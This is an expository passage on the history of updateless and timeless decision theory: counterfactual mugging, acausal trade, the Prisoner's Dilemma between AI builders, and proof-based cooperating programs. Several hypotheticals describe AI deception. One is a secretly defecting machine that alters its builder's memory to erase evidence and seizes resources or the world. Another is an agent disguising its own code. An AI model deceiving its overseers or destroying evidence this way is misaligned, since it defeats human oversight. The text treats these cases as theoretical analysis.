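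The action phase is a bigger problem. Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding. In everyday life, courts, reputations or the prospect of future business make them so, but agents in separate possible worlds have none of these, and no agreement phase in which to talk. The core can identify bargains worth making, but the reason to keep one still has to come from a link between the agents' choices. Nesov found the suggestion interesting, and on 16 July Dai published an introduction to cooperative game theory, *Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy*.

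A later commenter wondered whether "cooperation" was the right word, since an agent might bring about what looks like a mutual improvement just by adopting a better decision procedure, without recognisably dealing with anybody. Nesov conceded that it was better to speak only of "some acausal morally relevant interaction" in which the agents work on their own goals. He also rejected the way his earlier self, "Nesov_2009", had treated preferences as a sort of magical substance present in the parts of things.

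Finding partners was also a problem. Someone on the forum asked how agents scattered over so many possible worlds would find each other. A defender of the idea compared the task to planning for the future. People cannot pick out each valuable future in detail, but they can still choose actions that improve their prospects overall. Similarly, an agent might trade "in bulk" without knowing exactly who its partners were. The questioner doubted the comparison, since far fewer futures have much probability. The defender later agreed that the analogy was bad and no longer believed that a global trade was probably feasible, though it still seemed possible in theory.

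## Updateless decision theory, August 2009 to February 2010

Slepnev had asked in June for a statement of the new ideas in terms of programs, and Nesov had said the work was still in progress. Yudkowsky had talked for some time about a "timeless decision theory" (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs, but he had not published it. Dai saw little hope that he would publish it soon, and on 13 August 2009 posted a formal proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with some new ones (Dai, 2009). The proposal came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT chooses using its original probabilities over all worlds and does not discard the worlds its observations rule out.

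### An agent inside its worlds

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a decision, Y. The designer wants to know what S should be, so "Run S" doesn't answer the question of how to choose Y.

If S returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z, any program that calls S with that input receives Y instead of Z, and someone who knows the program can trace how this changes the rest of its run. The choice also has consequences for programs that never call S. Suppose a program calls S′, a different piece of code that always gives the same output as S for the same input. If S returns Y on input X, S′ does too. The relation can also be looser, with S′ returning only the first bit of S's output or agreeing with S on only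 some inputs. Dai called these the logical consequences of a choice. The link between S and S′ is a logical dependence, which holds because the two computations are related, even though neither causally influences the other.

Dai also models the physical universe as a program, one that contains S. Since the agent does not know which program its universe is, Dai gives it a list of world programs that it cares about, P1, P2 and so on. Running each program produces an execution history (E1 for P1, E2 for P2), which is a full record of what happens in that world. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to the whole list of histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩.

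This accommodates the worry Dai had raised in June about the Axiom of Independence. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, they reduce to a probability and a separate utility function for each world, as in the standard theory. If they do, a utility function over the whole list can still express them.

No real agent can work out everything that follows from its output, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the world programs would run for each possible output. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note from 2011, set out the definitions more strictly. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of returning Y on input X is

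EU<sub>X</sub>(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all possible lists of histories E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y these probabilities add up to 1. The agent computes the sum for every available output and returns the one with the highest total.

The formula resembles the one for expected utility in standard decision theory, but M covers everything that the agent's output makes more or less likely, whether or not the output causes it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference article by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, says this puts UDT closer to evidential decision theory in how it treats consequences, while TDT stayed closer to causal decision theory.

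### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example was Nesov's coin toss, with heads and tails swapped. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the world program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S answers "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program does not call S at all. It runs Omega's prediction routine to find out what S would have answered on heads, and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the AI ends up with these balances:

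| S's answer to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, as in Nesov's version, and S pays. Omega's predictions don't need to be perfect. Suppose it predicts payment with probability *a* if S would pay and with probability *b* if S would refuse. Paying is worth $50 + $5,000*a* and refusing is worth $100 + $5,000*b*, so S should pay whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.01. Dai said only that the margin must be "sufficiently large", and left the agent's mathematical intuition to estimate it by examining Omega's code.

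When S computes these averages, it has already received the input "heads". An agent that updated in the usual way would set the probability of tails to zero and count only the $100 loss, but S keeps both weights at one half. S may leave a world out of the calculation only if nothing in that world depends on S's output, because such a world adds the same amount to every option. The tails world contains no call to S, but it contains a prediction of S, so S includes it.

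An agent built this way can still learn from experience, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. The AI states a probability that the next ball is red, sees the ball, and repeats until the urn is empty. For each ball, it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best answers are 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same as Bayesian updating gives. S finds them without a rule for updating, because the balls drawn so far are its input and it looks for the best output for that input across all the orders in which the balls might come out.

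In the urn example, the answer given after two red balls earns points only in runs that begin with two red balls, so ignoring the other runs does no harm. But in the mugging, the answer given on heads determines the payment on tails. Under Dai's theory, updating is a shortcut that works in cases like the urn and fails in cases like the mugging.

Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite". Suppose a coin toss decides how many copies of you there will be. On tails, there is only one, who wakes in a red room. On heads, one copy wakes in a red room and a googolplex of others, an enormous number, wake in green rooms. You wake and see red. If you reason as though you were a randomly chosen copy, you will be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because on heads nearly every copy sees green. Dai's agent acts as if the chance of tails were still 50 percent, because its output affects one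 person in a red room in either case. Yudkowsky still thought that anyone who expected to face counterfactual muggings might have to accept the algorithm, unless someone found a simpler one that behaved as consistently.

The theory also covers an agent that hasn't prepared for Omega's offer. According to abramdemski and JoshuaFox, a UDT agent should behave as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having had to consider them all beforehand. An agent that follows causal decision theory will commit to paying if asked before Omega scans it, because the commitment then causes Omega's prediction, but will refuse if asked after the scan, even if nobody has yet seen how the coin landed.

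Dai's post shows that paying Omega follows from a simple, general procedure, but it gives no separate argument for scoring that policy by the odds the agent held before updating. Someone who thinks a rational agent should use everything it knows will therefore reject the formula for the same reason they refused to pay. Nesov, who favoured paying, described updatelessness on its own as "rather vacuous", because it achieves reflective consistency more or less by definition and doesn't specify how the agent should find its strategy.

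### Credit

Yudkowsky congratulated Dai in the comments but wrongly suspected that the coin puzzle came from Drescher. Dai replied that both the puzzle and the no-update solution were Nesov's, and took credit only for understanding the solution and restating it more clearly. He thought the idea had come from a comment by Nesov in a discussion of Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book about bargaining and threats. Nesov had suggested an upgrade for any decision theory that has trouble keeping commitments. With this upgrade, the agent sets aside what it has observed, makes a conditional decision ("if X, then A, else B"), and only then recalls whether X is true.

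Nesov said that he had been advocating this approach for months and had designed counterfactual mugging to show where it applies. He saw it as ordinary expected utility maximisation, applied to the choice of a whole strategy instead of a single act, and not as a new idea. Another commenter had noticed the same rule with a colleague about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not written it up properly, partly because it didn't explain how to reason about algorithms that refer to each other's output, and so did not seem to be the central insight. Dai remembered posting something similar to a mailing list in 2001 and thinking it was such an alien way to make decisions that probably nobody could practise it even if it worked.

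Yudkowsky and Dai independently arrived at the other half of the proposal, that an agent should consider the logical consequences of its program's output. Yudkowsky called this the key insight behind TDT, but conceded that TDT could not handle counterfactual mugging. Dai reached it through the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If that is so, Dai asked, what could the consequences of a choice be except logical ones? *Towards a New Decision Theory* recommends Tegmark's multiverse as the default setting, with an AI that has preferences over all of mathematics and tries to improve whichever parts depend on its decisions.

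Nesov's trading partners lived in possible worlds of which only one was actual, whereas all the worlds in Tegmark's multiverse are equally real. The calculation is the same in both cases, because the formula uses only a weight for each world. But an agent that refuses to make sacrifices for merely possible worlds might be willing to make them for real ones.

For a while the theory was also called "Nesov–Dai decision theory". Dai told Yudkowsky that it was not yet a reflectively consistent algorithm because it had "huge gaps that need to be filled".

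### Two copies who must choose differently

Dai found one of the gaps in February 2010. In his example, Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under the original theory, which Dai now called UDT1, an agent given the input "1" considers what would follow from answering A, and in particular what S would then return on the input "2".

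- If answering A implies that the other copy answers A, then by symmetry answering B implies that the other answers B. Both options appear to be worth nothing, although $10 is available.
- If answering A implies that the other copy answers B, then by symmetry answering B implies that the other answers A. Both options appear to be worth $10, so the agent may as well answer A. The other copy reasons in the same way, also answers A, and they get nothing.

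Dai had assumed that if the agent chose each output well, taking account of the links between its copies, the outputs would add up to the best overall policy. In this case they don't. The repaired version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

| Mapping | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A | A | $0 |
| S2 | B | B | $0 |
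| S3 | A | B | $10 |
| S4 | B | A | $10 |

S3 and S4 tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose, say, S3. Each copy looks at its number only after making this choice. Copy 1 then answers A and copy 2 answers B.

In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a mapping *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where M(*f*, E) is now the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implements *f*. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving X, returns *f*\*(X). No input appears in the formula, so the agent can do the whole calculation once, before observing anything, and then look up its answers. The number of mappings grows quickly, however. Two inputs with two outputs each give four mappings, and ten such inputs give 1,024.

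One reader objected that UDT1 could already solve the problem, because nobody had specified the mathematical intuition and one could build an agent whose intuition gave the right probabilities for this case. The reply was that this is cheating, because a suitably chosen intuition can make an agent do anything, and the designer would be putting in the answer by hand. The difficulty also goes beyond breaking ties. A contributor pointed out that if both copies slightly prefer one of the two successful arrangements, the tie disappears, but an agent that considers its outputs one at a time still has no evident way to work out what its own answer implies about the other copy's.

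abramdemski and JoshuaFox give an example in which an agent can get stuck in a bad habit. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on the other result. Suppose a UDT1 agent thinks its counterpart on the other side of the coin will choose $20 with probability *r*, whatever it does itself. Asking for $20 is then worth *r* × $20 and asking for $10 is worth (1 − *r*) × $10. If *r* is below one third, the agent asks for $10, and so does its counterpart, which confirms the low expectation. UDT1.1 compares the policies "always $10" and "always $20" directly and takes the $20.

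The repair brought Dai's formalism into line with Nesov's advice of June 2009 to compare whole strategies.

### The unsolved part: logical uncertainty

Both versions depend on the mathematical intuition, and Dai never explained how it works. The post lists this as an open problem, along with how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. Dai called even the use of expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics "a temporary placeholder".

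Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it already knows. This allows for uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about the output of a program the agent could in principle run, which is a mathematical fact with only one possible value. Uncertainty about such facts is called logical uncertainty. Dai remarked soon after the post that nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a statement like P = NP, an open question in computer science, or whether doing so made sense. A UDT agent is also uncertain about its own behaviour. abramdemski and JoshuaFox explain that the agent has to calculate what its possible actions would lead to in every world, but doesn't yet know what it will do in those worlds because it is still working that out.

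An agent can't decide by simply running the world programs, because they contain the agent, which would run them again, and so on without end. A reader suggested marking the places where a world program uses a prediction of the agent, filling in each possible output there in turn, and running the rest. In Newcomb's problem this leads to taking one box. The reply was that an AI that met Omega in real life would have to find those places by itself. Since no general method can recognise every program that behaves like a given one, the AI would need methods that are sometimes wrong, and so a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

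One of the open problems Slepnev listed, "agent simulates predictor", shows how much depends on the missing part. In it, the agent faces Newcomb's problem but has far more computing power than Omega. Omega can't simulate the agent, but it can reason that the agent will work out Omega's prediction, treat it as a known fact that its choice can't affect, and take both boxes. Omega therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with too little computing power to calculate the prediction would have done better. In effect, UDT is updating here on the result of a computation, although it doesn't update on observations.

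One contributor thought this no more troubling than losing to a rock with "two boxes" written on it, since the agent's decisions don't affect such a predictor. Thirteen years after the original exchange, another reader, who considered the problem still open, replied that Omega differs from a rock because it makes its prediction by reasoning about the agent's design. An agent that also ignored what it had computed would avoid this problem but face others, such as having to keep paying on a bet about a digit of pi after calculating the digit. abramdemski and JoshuaFox write that logical uncertainty is not yet properly formalised and that much of the research on UDT focuses on it.

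### What the theory adds to the fork, and what it leaves out

In Dai's terms, Nesov's fork, with agents A and B in different possible worlds, consists of two world programs, each with weight one half. One runs A's code and produces 1 unit of what A values if A keeps its resources, or 3 units of what B values if A gives them up. The other runs B's code, with the roles reversed. A's utility function covers both histories.

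In June it had been unclear who was supposed to do the calculation from before the fork, when neither agent existed. In Dai's formalism no one has to exist before the fork, because A does the calculation in its own world, using the weights written into its code. A doesn't reduce the weight of B's world when it finds itself in its own. A's designer decides whether the code gives B's world any weight at all, since Dai starts from the list of programs that the agent cares about and doesn't say what should be on it.

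The theory also explains how A's choice can matter in a world where A never exists. A later commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* pointed out that when one agent thinks about another, it may use a fact about the other's strategy. That strategy therefore "controls many more worlds" than those that run the agent it belongs to. If B decides what to do by working out what A would do, B's code contains something that stands to A as S′ stood to S, so B's action is a logical consequence of A's. The commenter added that this makes it very hard to determine which world programs contain the agent.

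A's best choice depends on B's code. A should give if B gives exactly when A would, and keep if B always gives or never gives. UDT gets each case right, provided A's mathematical intuition describes B correctly.

The same reasoning applies to threats as well as mutually beneficial deals, and abramdemski and JoshuaFox use a threat to illustrate the theory. Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. After a small theft, revenge would only cost her more, so a causal decision theorist would not take revenge, and Bob steals if he foresees this. Under UDT, Alice should carry out the threat if Bob rarely steals from people who do. If a theft costs her 10, revenge costs another 30, and Bob is certain to steal from her otherwise, the threat is worth carrying out as long as it reduces the chance of theft below one in four. Alice gains because Bob's behaviour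 depends on her policy, and the calculation is the same even though Bob would have preferred her to have a different one.

The problem is harder when B is also a UDT agent. A has to estimate what B will do given each of A's own outputs, while B is estimating the same thing about A, and the theory doesn't specify what either should conclude. The repair of February 2010 doesn't help, because it relied on both copies having the same code and wanting the same thing. Suppose A and B each tried to extend it by choosing the best joint policy for the two of them. A's utility function favours the policy in which A keeps and B gives, which is worth 2 to A, while B's favours the reverse. Each carries out its part of the policy it prefers, so both keep and each gets 0.5, when each could have had 1.5 if both had given.

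For a deal, A's giving must therefore also make B's giving sufficiently more likely, and vice versa. Dai and Yudkowsky argued at length in the comments on the August post about whether agents with different origins and goals are linked in this way.

By February, Dai doubted that such links alone could produce fair cooperation. If attention to logical dependence could not even make two copies of one agent choose different letters, it seemed unlikely to lead agents with different code and preferences to a "good and fair" outcome. Dai thought the general problem might be unsolvable in that form and suggested instead first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences, as Slepnev had been doing, and then working out how to get the agents to join.

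## August 2009: are the choices of separate agents linked?

The condition for giving in Nesov's fork is that each agent's giving makes the other's sufficiently more likely. Two copies of one program can easily meet this condition. Dai and Yudkowsky argued at length in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* about whether agents with different makers and goals can meet it too.

Yudkowsky and Dai had discussed a similar question years earlier on a mailing list. Yudkowsky suspected that superrationality would be far more common among minds more advanced than ours. Dai asked why anyone should expect that, since game theorists did not generally accept the principle. Yudkowsky answered that a decision is correlated with the decisions of all sufficiently similar processes, wherever they run.

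### Two builders and two machines

In Dai's scenario, Omega asks two people, each at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Nesov, to design an AI each. The AIs first face some puzzles alone, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. They then play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, without seeing each other's source code. Each builder receives utility equal to their AI's total score.

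Dai did not think it irrational for two people to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. People who would defect themselves should want their machines to defect too, even if this required an exception in a decision theory that otherwise recommended taking one box and paying Omega. But a theory that needs an exception is probably wrong somewhere, so Dai asked whether a single rule could lead to defecting in the one case and to taking one box and paying Omega in the others.

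Yudkowsky asked what was wrong with the machines cooperating and "everyone living happily ever after". Dai replied that he didn't want them to defect, but expected that they would. He thought cooperation might be possible if a machine could prove what its code was. Otherwise each machine could know at most that the other had probably arrived at the same decision theory, which Dai did not consider enough.

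Dai's own candidate for a theory without exceptions, which he called XDT, has the machine do what its builder would want. Suppose the builder had unlimited time to write a table listing the best output for every possible input. The machine works out what the builder would have entered for the input it receives, and returns that output. One reader named this "pass the buck" decision theory. Dai conjectured that a machine built this way by a causal decision theorist would take one box in Newcomb's problem, at least if Omega makes its prediction after the machine is built, and would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

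Dai thought that an XDT machine can't do worse than a TDT machine in the same world, provided nobody can tell the two apart before they play. He added that a world full of XDT machines would do worse than a world full of TDT machines. So the builders' choice between the theories is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Dai's argument for XDT assumes that the builders' choices aren't linked.

### TDT's condition for cooperating

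TDT was still unpublished, and one reader asked what everybody using the name thought they were talking about. Yudkowsky explained that he had been saving the idea for a PhD thesis and using the puzzle it solved to test would-be AI researchers. On 19 August he posted a list of starting ideas, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

In the argument with Dai, he spelled out what the theory implies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A TDT agent cooperates if and only if its choosing to cooperate makes it sufficiently more likely that the other agent cooperates. The payoffs determine how much more likely is sufficient. Take the game from the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player loses 1. As with the fork, let *g* and *k* be the probabilities that the other player cooperates if the agent does and if it doesn't.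 The agent then expects

- from cooperating: 2*g* − (1 − *g*) = 3*g* − 1
- from defecting: 3*k*.

It should cooperate when *g* − *k* is greater than one third, which happens to be the figure for the fork as well. Other payoffs give other thresholds. In Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, humanity plays against a paperclip maximizer for a substance that can either cure people or make paperclips:

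| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Here cooperating saves 2*g* billion lives on average and defecting saves 1 + 2*k* billion, so *g* − *k* has to exceed one half.

Dai had been treating TDT as a policy of cooperating with other users of TDT. Yudkowsky objected that nobody wanted to build machines that simply cooperate. A TDT agent defects against an opponent whose choice doesn't depend on its own, including one that cooperates unconditionally. It would even defect against people who cooperate from a sense of honour, because honour doesn't make their cooperation conditional on the agent's. Yudkowsky's answer to Dai's question about exceptions was that wherever a builder ought to program a machine to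 defect, a plain TDT machine will work that out and defect.

### The lone defector

Dai tried to reduce the case for cooperation to absurdity. In his example, all the builders make machines that cooperate with one another, except one who has a brain lesion. The lesion leaves his skills intact but causes him to build a defector without realising it. His machine takes everyone else's "lunch money", or takes over the world.

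One commenter replied that "Lesion Man just got lucky". Nobody can copy his success by acquiring a lesion on purpose, because that would amount to deciding to defect. Yudkowsky added that the trick works only if such lesions are rare and unpredictable. If lesions are common enough, TDT machines will no longer be confident that they are facing other TDT machines, and will start to defect.

The payoffs above show where that happens. Suppose a share *e* of all machines are hidden defectors and the rest run TDT and make matching choices. If the TDT machines cooperate, each averages 2(1 − *e*) − *e*, or 2 − 3*e*, while each defector averages 3(1 − *e*).

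| Share of hidden defectors | Average for a TDT machine | Average for a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.20 |

A defector always scores exactly 1 more than a TDT machine that cooperates. The TDT machines still do better by cooperating than by all defecting, which would give everyone 0, until the share of defectors reaches two thirds. The threshold is much lower when exploitation does more damage. If a machine loses 98 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, TDT machines should stop cooperating once 2 percent of the others are defectors.

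Dai then replaced the lesion with a difference of opinion. In this version, Yudkowsky's intuition is correct and Yudkowsky persuades everyone of it except Dai, who is "too stupid to realize it". Dai pretends to agree and builds a machine that runs TDT but defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The machine first alters Dai's memory so that he sincerely believes he built an ordinary TDT machine, which destroys the last evidence. It then beats every other machine. Dai argued that this was much more likely than a convenient lesion, because someone is bound to hold his view and resist persuasion. He asked why he should change his mind instead of winning.

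Yudkowsky replied that the plan works only if the other machines expect cooperation. If building a secret defector is the smart thing to do, then machines that understand builders well will expect secret defectors, and will defect too. Erasing the evidence about one builder doesn't help if the other machines can reconstruct that builder's reasoning.

In a related discussion, where Omega's machines could read an opponent's code, Dai suggested that an agent might rewrite itself to look like one that had always been a defector, so that nobody could treat the two differently. Nesov answered that others could still infer that an apparent natural defector was probably an agent in disguise. The disguise becomes less useful as more agents adopt it.

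Dai's older article *Smart Losers* had raised the same problem for people. In it, intelligent players can tell which rounds of a game are unobserved and defect in them, so less intelligent players learn to avoid playing with them. Yudkowsky urged Dai to retract the article, arguing that smart players would foresee this reaction and cooperate even when unobserved. Dai declined. He replied that the less intelligent players can't simulate the smart ones, and that a mutant that defects in secret could easily exploit a population that cooperates when unobserved. Yudkowsky did not dispute that evolution works this way, but thought it irrelevant to how a machine should decide.

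### Dai's case for defecting against an alien

Dai next set out the argument in eleven numbered steps and asked Yudkowsky which, if any, he rejected. Dai began by claiming that evolution could not have produced TDT and that, until a few years earlier, almost everyone had used a different decision procedure, which defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that some people might switch to TDT after hearing of it, if human brains are flexible enough to run it. Once a large enough share of an identifiable group had publicly switched, the TDT members should cooperate with everyone in the group. But if defectors can use their winnings to multiply or seize more resources, that share must be close to 100 percent, because a single defector could end up with everything.

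Dai thought it unlikely that nearly all skilled AI designers would switch. Those who did would build TDT machines, and the rest would build other kinds. A TDT machine that couldn't tell which kind it was facing would cooperate only when the gains were large and the possible damage small. The other machines would do better, though caution would limit the TDT machines' losses.

The last step extended this to an AI built by aliens. An alien AI runs TDT only if its creator did. With no other information about the creator, a TDT machine facing one has to estimate what fraction of the universe's AI builders use TDT. Evolution doesn't produce TDT, and Dai saw no reason for it to produce minds that adopt TDT when they discover it. The fraction is therefore probably low, and the TDT machine will probably defect.

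Yudkowsky accepted steps three to nine, including the conclusion that machines of the other kind would do better in a mixed population. He also agreed that TDT was "too elegant to arise by evolution". He thought true one-shot dilemmas were too rare in our ancestors' lives for natural selection to have dealt with them, and he challenged Dai to name one that any human had ever faced, with payoffs measured in descendants. But he rejected the claim that evolved minds would seldom adopt TDT, because he thought many different starting points would lead to it.

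Dai objected that an unconditional defector has no reason to convert to TDT. If it can't prove that it has changed, other agents have to treat it the same way whether or not it has. Converting would only make it cooperate in some games where it could have defected, which loses utility if the other player's choice is held constant. Yudkowsky answered that holding the other player's choice constant is like holding the contents of Newcomb's boxes constant, and "presumes the answer". Dai pointed out that this reply attributed TDT reasoning to an agent that had not yet adopted TDT.

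Dai was right about this, and Yudkowsky said he had already granted the point for machines that follow pure causal decision theory. If such a machine rewrites itself at 7:00 a.m., the new code will take one box against an Omega that looks at 7:01, but will still take both against one that looked at 6:59. Yudkowsky thought humans were different, because they feel at least some pull towards taking one box when the stakes are high enough. He thought anyone who bothered to invent TDT would find it silly to give different answers to two Omegas that had seen the same thing a couple of minutes apart. He conceded that such considerations were hard to formalise.

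### Guessing someone else's code

Yudkowsky also argued that Dai's own reasoning assumed a link between the builders. Dai had said that each builder would defect because the builders' minds were "logically independent", but he had used one argument to reach the same conclusion about all of them. If every builder defects because defecting is the smart thing to do, their choices have a common source. Yudkowsky wrote that the builders were physically independent but that "logically, they are extremely dependent".

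Dai insisted that in his scenario nobody could know or guess anyone else's code. He suggested that two machines from different planets might be able to fake any evidence about themselves. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was guessing the machines' code every time he argued that they would defect. Yudkowsky thought Dai saw modelling another agent as a formal procedure of closely inspecting its source code, and so didn't notice when he was doing it informally.

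Yudkowsky illustrated the link with trade between stars. If we watched three encounters between unrelated species and both sides cooperated each time, we would expect cooperation in a fourth. If both sides defected each time, we would expect defection. Nothing physical connects the encounters, so our expectation must rest on the species having reasoned in similar ways. He compared this to factoring 123,456 in two distant galaxies. Both calculations give 2⁶ × 3 × 643, although no signal passes between them.

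This is a good argument against treating independence as the default, but the star example shows only that one encounter can be evidence about another. For cooperation to be worthwhile, the agent's own choice has to be strong enough evidence about its opponent's choice, given the payoffs. Suppose nearly all species defect because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Their behaviour is then highly correlated, but a visitor who has rejected that reasoning learns nothing about its opponent from its own choice. For the visitor, *g* and *k* are both close to zero, and it should defect. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying that if agents choose for all sorts of unrelated reasons, the rare TDT agents among them will correctly defect.

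Dai came close to measuring the link when he tried to state the problem formally. He imagined some species in which everyone shares Yudkowsky's intuition and builds TDT machines, and others in which everyone shares Dai's and builds XDT machines. In a mixed species such as ours, some individuals have no strong intuition and decide by formal argument. Dai counted the forum's readers among these undecided builders. He argued that their decision is linked mainly to the decisions of undecided builders elsewhere, so they should choose XDT if such builders are rare.

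With the payoffs used above, "rare" means less than a third of all builders. Let *d* be the share of builders who are undecided, *t* the share committed to TDT and *b* the share committed to XDT. If the undecided builders choose TDT, their machines average 2(*t* + *d*) − *b*. If they choose XDT, their machines average 3*t*, assuming the committed TDT machines still cooperate. Since the three shares add up to 1, XDT is better whenever *d* is below one third. A TDT agent that believed these figures would reach the same conclusion, because *d* is its *g* − *k*.

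The remaining disagreement was largely over the factual question of how many of the universe's builders reason alike. Dai noted that even dividing builders into those who reason alike and those who don't was too simple, because intuitions may come from unconscious calculations that resemble explicit ones. If so, undecided builders are also partly linked to the others. He wondered whether anyone could make sense of such problems before there was a formal theory of logical correlation. He and Yudkowsky both ended up proposing to leave the estimate to the AI.

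### Dependence doesn't choose the outcome

Nesov wrote that merely knowing another agent exists creates some logical dependence between the two. How to use such a "minuscule amount" of dependence was a separate question, but he saw no difference in kind between this case and that of agents who know each other well.

Later forum discussions clarified the limits of such links. In one commenter's example, a perfect simulation of your mind leaves on a spaceship. As long as neither of you receives anything from outside, you can "control" what it does, because the two computations are identical. You can't use this to pass on news that only you have received, since the news would make the computations differ. If you both receive the same news, the computations remain identical. Two machines running the same decision theory may also have different information, and one commenter in the August thread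 had already noted that they need not make the same choice.

Nesov also denied that cooperation follows when two agents know that they both use TDT. Nesov wrote that switching from causal decision theory "merely opens up the possibility" of cooperation. As in the fork, there are many efficient outcomes if one player may cooperate with some probability while the other always does. Nesov called the choice among these outcomes bargaining, and saw no reason to expect that both players would always cooperate fully. In a later discussion, another participant explained that an argument from symmetry works only if swapping the two players, along with what each wants, leaves the game unchanged.

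A commenter asked Yudkowsky how to calculate which outcome two agents will choose in an asymmetrical game if they run identical copies of TDT and both know it. One agent's payoffs are in human lives and the other's are in paperclips, with no way to convert one into the other. Nobody in the thread had an answer, and Yudkowsky had already said that there were timeless decision problems he couldn't handle.

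Suppose two deals are available. Compared with no deal, the first saves 3 billion more lives and makes 2 more paperclips, while the second saves 2 billion more lives and makes 5 more paperclips. A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash picks the deal with the larger product of gains, which is the second, since 10 is more than 6. Another rule adds the gains, which requires an exchange rate between lives and paperclips. It picks the first deal if a billion lives count for more than three paperclips. Agents with identical code will apply the same rule, but agents with different origins may not, so each may carry out its part of a different deal even if both are willing to trade and know that the other is.

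More computing power can do harm here, as it does in "agent simulates predictor". Dai imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the player who moves second has enough computing power to simulate the first completely. The second player calculates the first player's move, treats it as fixed, and defects. The first player foresees this and also defects. Nesov asked why the second player would cause such a bad result. Dai replied that under his formulation of UDT, the second player had no choice, because its mathematical intuition might run the simulation anyway.

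### Programs that can read each other

During the exchange, Dai admitted that Slepnev might be right and that they would need formal mathematics to settle the matter. Slepnev supplied some in a July 2010 post, *AI cooperation in practice*. He described two programs that know their own source code and each other's. Each searches all proofs up to some enormous length for one showing that the two programs return the same output. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The two programs cooperate even if their code is quite different. Slepnev presented this as a formal version of Yudkowsky's rule that you should cooperate exactly when the other player will cooperate if and only if you do.

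Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed the idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The simplest program they studied, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem certain to get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. They escape because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a sufficiently strong system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument runs as follows:

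1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So if P is provable, P is true.
3. The system can carry out step 2 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

A FairBot facing an unconditional defector finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects, and nobody can exploit it. Earlier proposals had programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so an extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. Different programmers, such as Dai's builders, can write FairBots that cooperate with each other. FairBot also cooperates with opponents who would have cooperated anyway, which a TDT agent would not do. The 2014 paper therefore describes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent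 would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBots and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

These programs have unlimited time to look for proofs. The mathematician Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches and showed that programs considering only proofs up to a given length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

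Proof-based reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) considered a program that sounds friendlier than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other. If there were a proof that both defect, each would find it and defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists. This confirms Nesov's point, because the two programs' choices are linked as tightly as those of two FairBots, yet the outcome is worse for both.

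### When the code is hidden

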